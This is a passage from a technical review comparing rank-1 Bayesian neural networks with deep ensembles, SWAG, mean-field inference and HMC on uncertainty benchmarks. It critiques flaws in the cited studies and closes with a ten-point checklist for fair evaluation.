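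Training time depends heavily on the number of epochs. On hospital records, Toure and Stephens trained a deep ensemble of five in 221 seconds and a rank-1 network in 503 seconds. The rank-1 network took longer because it trained for 256 epochs, while each ensemble member trained for 32. On text, the ensemble took 65 minutes and the rank-1 network took 12.5 minutes.

A method with carefully tuned settings has an advantage over a competitor run with default ones. Large improvements are also easy when the ordinary network used as the baseline is weak, as with the overfitted language-model adapters.

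Each cell in the table shows the method with the lowest NLL within a given limit, based on the CIFAR results of Dusenberry and colleagues. A pass is one run through the full-width network, Wide ResNet-28-10. Both ensembles have four members.

| Limit | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million stored numbers | Half-width ensemble, 0.115 | Cauchy rank-1, 0.74 | Cauchy rank-1, 0.689 | Cauchy rank-1, 2.04 |
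| 37 million stored numbers and four passes | Half-width ensemble, 0.115 | Gaussian rank-1 and half-width ensemble, 0.84 | Gaussian rank-1, 0.692 | Half-width ensemble, 2.19 |
| Four passes | Full-width ensemble, 0.114 | Full-width ensemble, 0.81 | Full-width ensemble, 0.666 | Half-width ensemble, 2.19 |
| One pass | Half-width ensemble, 0.115 | Half-width ensemble, 0.84 | Half-width ensemble, 0.694 | Half-width ensemble, 2.19 |

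The Cauchy rank-1 network has the best result in three of the four columns when only storage is limited, but it uses 16 passes. The half-width ensemble is much more competitive than its size suggests. It takes as much storage as a rank-1 network and predicts with a quarter of the Gaussian version's computation. If its members train for as many epochs as an ordinary network, it also needs only about a fifth of the training computation.

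### Images and hospital records in 2020

Dusenberry and colleagues trained most of the competing methods themselves and averaged the image results over ten random seeds. All the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s, and the corrupted images cover 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels.

| ImageNet | NLL | Accuracy | ECE | NLL, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.943 | 76.1% | 0.039 | 3.20 | 40.5% |
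| BatchEnsemble | 0.951 | 76.5% | 0.053 | 3.23 | 41.4% |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.886 | 77.3% | 0.017 | 2.95 | 42.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.877 | 77.5% | 0.031 | 2.98 | 42.1% |

These are the best results for rank-1 networks in any of the comparisons. The rank-1 network achieved 86% of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL while storing less than 2% more than a single network. It was also better calibrated and slightly better on corrupted images. An earlier Markov chain Monte Carlo method with nine stored networks had about the same NLL, 0.888. But the ImageNet comparison did not include an ensemble of smaller networks with the same total storage, which was the strongest competitor of that size on CIFAR-10.

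The size of the ImageNet ensemble is also uncertain. The table lists 146.7 million parameters for it, which is not a multiple of ResNet-50's 25.6 million. Four ResNet-50s would have 102 million. The listed number is four times the 36.68 million given for a CIFAR model, so it was probably copied from there.

The mean-field network stored twice as many parameters as an ordinary network but had a worse NLL, at 0.214 compared with 0.159 on CIFAR-10 and 1.030 compared with 0.875 on CIFAR-100. The results with IVON suggest that it did worse largely because of how it was trained.

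Dusenberry and colleagues overstate their CIFAR-100 results when they write that rank-1 networks beat deep ensembles of the same size by a significant margin on every metric. The Cauchy version does so on every metric except calibration on corrupted images, where its ECE is 0.142 compared with the ensemble's 0.111. The Gaussian version roughly ties with the half-width ensemble, with an NLL of 0.692 compared with 0.694, an accuracy of 81.3% compared with 81.5%, and an ECE of 0.018 compared with 0.017.

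The paper's text and table also differ on the hospital records. The text describes the rank-1 network as better than all other baselines, but the deep ensemble leads on every measure in the table. AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a model picks out the few patients who die.

| Hospital records, test set | NLL | AUC-PR | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.213 | 0.390 | 0.0135 |
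| BatchEnsemble | 0.215 | 0.391 | 0.0162 |
| All weights random | 0.221 | 0.373 | 0.0161 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.209 | 0.391 | 0.0132 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.0103 |

Dusenberry and colleagues quote published CIFAR-10 scores for SWAG and subspace inference instead of running the methods themselves. The published experiments used the same architecture but started from a better ordinary network.

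| CIFAR-10 | NLL, ordinary network | NLL with the method | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 0.129 | 0.112 | 13% | 96.4% |
| Subspace inference | 0.129 | 0.108 | 16% | 96.3% |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.159 | 0.128 | 19% | 96.3% |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 0.159 | 0.120 | 25% | 96.5% |

SWAG and subspace inference have the lower NLL, and rank-1 networks have the larger improvement. Neither ranking is fair, because a better starting network lowers the final NLL but leaves less room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, SWAG has the larger improvement, reducing the NLL by 24%, compared with 21% for both rank-1 versions. The baselines may differ partly because Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, while the ordinary network in the rank-1 experiments trained for 200. A fair comparison would require fitting SWAG to the network from the rank-1 experiments or training a rank-1 network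 with the longer schedule.

### Real distribution shift

Artificial corruptions are convenient, but they may not resemble the changes a model encounters in use. Seligmann and colleagues used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. For example, the test photographs of wild animals come from new camera locations, and the test images of cells come from new batches of experiments.

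Seligmann and colleagues tested a rank-1 network in roughly its original form on only one of the six tasks, estimating wealth from satellite images. For that task, they trained the whole network from scratch with five components. For the other five, they fine-tuned a pretrained network and put the random factors on its last layers only, so all draws share the same features, whereas a deep ensemble consists of several complete fine-tuned networks. Each prediction used ten draws, but they don't state how they divided these among the components.

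Each cell in the table gives a task's main score, where higher is better, followed by its calibration error. For wealth, the score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations with the true values, and the calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. Macro F1 weights rare and common species equally.

| Task and score | One network | SWAG | Rank-1 | Deep ensemble |
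|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, correlation | 0.487, 0.382 | 0.473, 0.386 | 0.509, 0.212 | 0.520, 0.283 |
| Animals, macro F1 | 0.280, 0.140 | 0.302, 0.117 | 0.265, 0.078 | 0.312, 0.019 |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 0.310, 0.526 | 0.308, 0.501 | 0.296, 0.497 | 0.342, 0.271 |
| Cells, accuracy | 0.083, 0.262 | 0.086, 0.301 | 0.043, 0.078 | 0.122, 0.071 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 0.420, 0.353 | 0.448, 0.197 | 0.540, 0.373 | 0.419, 0.349 |

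On the wealth task, the differences in correlation are too small to rank the methods, since each has a margin of error of about 0.07. The rank-1 network is clearly better calibrated than the ensemble, and it trained in about four-fifths of the time. It might have trained faster still with low-precision arithmetic, which the ordinary networks used but which made variational training unstable.

The results from the last-layer networks are mixed. On the animal photographs, the rank-1 network had the lowest macro F1 in the table, but its accuracy was 75.0%, almost the same as the ensemble's 75.2% and well above the single network's 70.8%. It apparently did well on common species and badly on rare ones. On the cell images, which have 1,139 classes, its accuracy was half the single network's, and its calibration error was low only because it was rarely confident. Last-layer mean-field inference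 failed in the same way, and changing the width of the prior or the weight of the KL term did not make it competitive.

On toxic-comment classification, the rank-1 network's worst-group accuracy was 12 points higher than a single network's. Last-layer mean-field inference did almost as well, at 0.537, so neither the rank-1 structure nor the multiple components can explain much of the gain. The rank-1 network was also overconfident. Its accuracy over all comments was within 0.1 points of the single network's, but its NLL was 0.319, compared with 0.207 for the single network.

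The margins of error for the ensembles are too small. For three of the image tasks, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different one. Any two of these ensembles share four of their five members, so their scores vary less than those of independent ensembles would. One table also seems to contain the wrong numbers. It lists the deep ensemble's accuracy as 75.2% on both familiar and shifted animal photographs, while the single network's accuracy drops from 81.3% on the familiar photographs to 70.8% on the shifted ones. The paper's conclusion that ensembles are less accurate than single models on familiar photographs is probably the result of scoring the ensembles on the wrong images.

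### Closeness to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A method can predict well without approximating the posterior. To measure the approximation itself, Seligmann and colleagues compared predictions on CIFAR-10 with those of the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) run described earlier. Their measure is the total variation distance between two sets of class probabilities p and q:

TV = ½ Σ_c |p_c − q_c|

The measure is 0.2 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), and it was averaged over the test images. All methods used ResNet-20, a much smaller network than Wide ResNet-28-10. The rank-1 network used 50 draws per prediction, which cannot be split evenly among its four components.

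In the table, average confidence is the accuracy minus the signed calibration error.

| Clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | NLL | Average confidence | TV from HMC | Same class as HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | 0.296 | 97.0% | 0.172 | 90.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.174 | 94.1% | 0.144 | 92.3% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 0.250 | 87.9% | 0.130 | 91.0% |
| Rank-1 | 88.1% | 0.363 | 84.0% | 0.116 | 91.0% |
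| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 0.258 | 84.1% | 0.107 | 92.7% |
| HMC | 90.3% | 0.320 | 83.5% | 0 | 100% |

The rank-1 network is closer to HMC in total variation than SWAG or the deep ensemble, although it is the least accurate method in the table. The order is the same on mildly corrupted images, where rank-1 has a distance of 0.165 and an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 0.179 and 87.6% for SWAG and 0.196 and 90.3% for the ensemble.

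Much of the rank-1 network's advantage seems to come from matching HMC's low confidence. Both are underconfident on clean images. The average total variation from HMC is at least the difference in average confidence. For the ensemble, this difference is 0.106 and the average total variation is 0.144. For the rank-1 network, the difference is only 0.005. The ensemble's predicted class matches HMC's more often than the rank-1 network's does. Lowering the ensemble's confidence with a temperature might therefore bring it closer to HMC than the rank-1 network is, but with worse calibration.

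Matching HMC closely also doesn't guarantee that a method is right. On the most heavily corrupted images, HMC's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network. Sharma and colleagues showed that the HMC chains disagree with each other on such images, so the reference itself is uncertain. A rank-1 network also approximates a different posterior, over r and s for a learned W, so even perfect inference would not reproduce a posterior over all the weights.

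### Hospital records, air quality and text in 2026

Toure and Stephens compared rank-1 noise, SWAG, mean-field inference, deep ensembles and their own W = ABᵀ factorisation on three tasks: predicting deaths in intensive care, hourly air pollution in Beijing and the sentiment of film reviews. For unfamiliar inputs, they used newborn patients, air measurements from Guangzhou and news articles.

Their rank-1 baseline appears to have only one component. They describe no mixture, and their parameter counts also suggest a single component. For example, their network for handwritten digits, with layers of 784, 1,200, 1,200 and 10 units, has 2,395,210 weights and biases. One Gaussian component adds 2 × (1,984 + 2,400 + 1,210) = 11,188 parameters, which brings the total to 2,406,398, the number they list.

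Each cell below lists the NLL, the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs, and the number of stored parameters, in that order. For air quality, the first value is instead the share of true values that fall inside 95% prediction intervals.

| Method | Hospital records | Air quality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.284, –, 22,400 | –, –, 33,000 | 0.490, –, 9.9M |
| Rank-1 | 0.317, 0.705, 23,300 | 45%, 0.580, 66,000 | 0.507, 0.613, 10.0M |
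| SWAG | 0.359, 0.634, 470,000 | 97%, 0.585, 1.18M | 0.556, 0.613, 208M |
| Mean-field | 0.401, 0.770, 44,800 | 79%, 0.492, 132,000 | 0.552, 0.622, 19.8M |
| W = ABᵀ | 0.433, 0.802, 13,600 | 79%, 0.710, 47,000 | 0.527, 0.640, 1.5M |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.300, 0.738, 112,000 | 31%, 0.730, 330,000 | 0.434, 0.657, 49.6M |

The ABᵀ network needs the least storage of the Bayesian methods and detects unfamiliar inputs better than the rank-1 network on all three tasks, but its probabilities are worse than the rank-1 network's on hospital records and text. On familiar data from those two tasks, an ordinary network gives better probabilities, measured by NLL, than any of the four single Bayesian networks.

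The NLLs for hospital records are hard to interpret. In the test set, 8.6% of patients died. Predicting that probability for every patient gives an NLL of 0.293, which is better than every method in the table except the single network. Yet the models learned something, because they rank patients by risk well. Their NLLs are probably poor because training counted each death about 12 times as much as each survival, which raises the predicted probabilities of death far above the real rate. If so, the NLL mostly measures how strongly each method overpredicts deaths.

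The coverage figures for air quality probably don't compare the same kind of interval. SWAG's intervals include measurement noise and average 87 units wide. The ensemble predicts pollution slightly more accurately than SWAG but covers only 31% of the true values, so its intervals must be far narrower. They probably reflect only the disagreement between its members, although the paper's appendix describes adding a noise variance. If so, the rank-1 network's 45% coverage is evidence that its draws disagree less than those of the ABᵀ network, but not that its complete predictions are badly calibrated. Estimating the noise from validation errors and adding it to every method's intervals should bring the coverage of all the methods much closer to 95%.

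The parameter counts for air quality are also unreliable. The table lists 33,000 for one network and 330,000 for five, but the layer sizes in the appendix give about 54,000 for one network.

On hospital records and text, OOD detection used epistemic uncertainty as the score, so a single network gets an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Its ordinary confidence might detect some unfamiliar inputs, but the comparison doesn't include that score.

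In a smaller test on text, Toure and Stephens combined five ABᵀ networks. The combination had an NLL of 0.415 and an AUROC of 0.731, both better than the deep ensemble's. The five networks together store 7.4 million numbers, fewer than one ordinary network does, but they used 100 forward passes per prediction, while the deep ensemble used five. This result comes from a single training run. If it holds up, it is another case where several small networks perform better than one large network within the same storage limit.

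### Why the studies disagree

The rank-1 networks in these studies have little in common beyond using two vectors to form each perturbation. The table leaves out the 2020 experiment on hospital records, which used more draws.

| | Dusenberry and colleagues | Seligmann and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Seligmann and colleagues, most WILDS tasks | Toure and Stephens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 4 | 4 | Usually 5 | Apparently 1 |
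| Random factors | Nearly every layer | Whole network | Last layers | Whole network |
| Starting weights | Random | Random | Pretrained | Random |
| Passes or draws per prediction | 4 or 16 | 50 | 10 | 150 to 512 |

On CIFAR-10, adding rank-1 noise raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% in the original experiments by Dusenberry and colleagues, but lowered it from 92.5% to 88.1% in those of Seligmann and colleagues. Both used the same number of components, and more draws can't explain a loss. Network size is a plausible cause, because ResNet-20 has little spare capacity and four components have to share it under added noise. Smaller TabM networks could also support fewer members. Tuning may matter too, because Dusenberry and colleagues searched extensively for settings for rank-1 networks, while Seligmann and colleagues trained nearly all their methods with one learning-rate schedule. No experiment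 separates the effects of network size and tuning.

The weak results of Toure and Stephens have a more obvious explanation. In the original experiments, going from one component to eight improved every metric, but Toure and Stephens used only one, so their network lacked much of what made the method work. Its noise was also erratic. With identical settings, the average epistemic uncertainty was 0.210 on handwritten digits and 0.004 on pictures of clothing. On the clothing, the posterior had nearly collapsed to a point, and the network's NLL was 0.693, compared with 0.319 for the ABᵀ network. Toure and Stephens conclude that rank-1 perturbations aren't expressive enough to represent epistemic uncertainty, but their results support this only for one component trained their way, not for a mixture.

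The choice of ranks may also have favoured the ABᵀ network. The ranks were picked by comparing calibration and OOD detection across candidates, and the only OOD data the paper describes for each task are the data in the final test, so the ranks may have been picked using the test data. The paper reports no similar search for the rank-1 network.

The most consistent result is that deep ensembles with full-sized members have a lower NLL than rank-1 networks on in-distribution data, which holds in every comparison here that reports both. They also do better on most of the shifted WILDS tasks. Rank-1 networks do better mainly on corrupted images, on calibration in some settings, and on storage.

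### A checklist

These checks apply both to reading a comparison and to running one.

1. List the stored numbers, the computation per prediction and the training computation for every method. Recalculate the parameter counts from the layer sizes, since published counts are often wrong.
2. Include an ensemble of smaller networks with the same total storage. Without it, a method that looks good for its size may be losing to a simpler use of the same memory.
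3. Start every method from the same architecture, data augmentation and training schedule. Then check whether the ordinary network does about as well as it does in other papers.
4. Give each method the same number of tuning runs, and choose the settings without looking at the shifted or unfamiliar test data.
5. For a rank-1 network, find the number of components, the layers with random factors, the weight of the KL term and the number of draws. One component, or factors on the last layer only, is a different method from the original.
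6. Measure how much the draws and components disagree before blaming poor uncertainty on the rank. The posterior may have collapsed in training.
7. Fit a temperature for each classifier, or a noise variance for each regression model, on validation data. Compare calibration and coverage before and after, because a difference that disappears needed only one extra number to fix.
8. Score a trivial forecast, such as the class frequencies, and test OOD detection with a single network's confidence.
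9. Use independently trained ensembles for the margins of error.
10. Report accuracy, NLL and calibration together, on familiar and shifted data. On the cell images, the calibration error alone would have made a network that was wrong 96% of the time look like one of the best.
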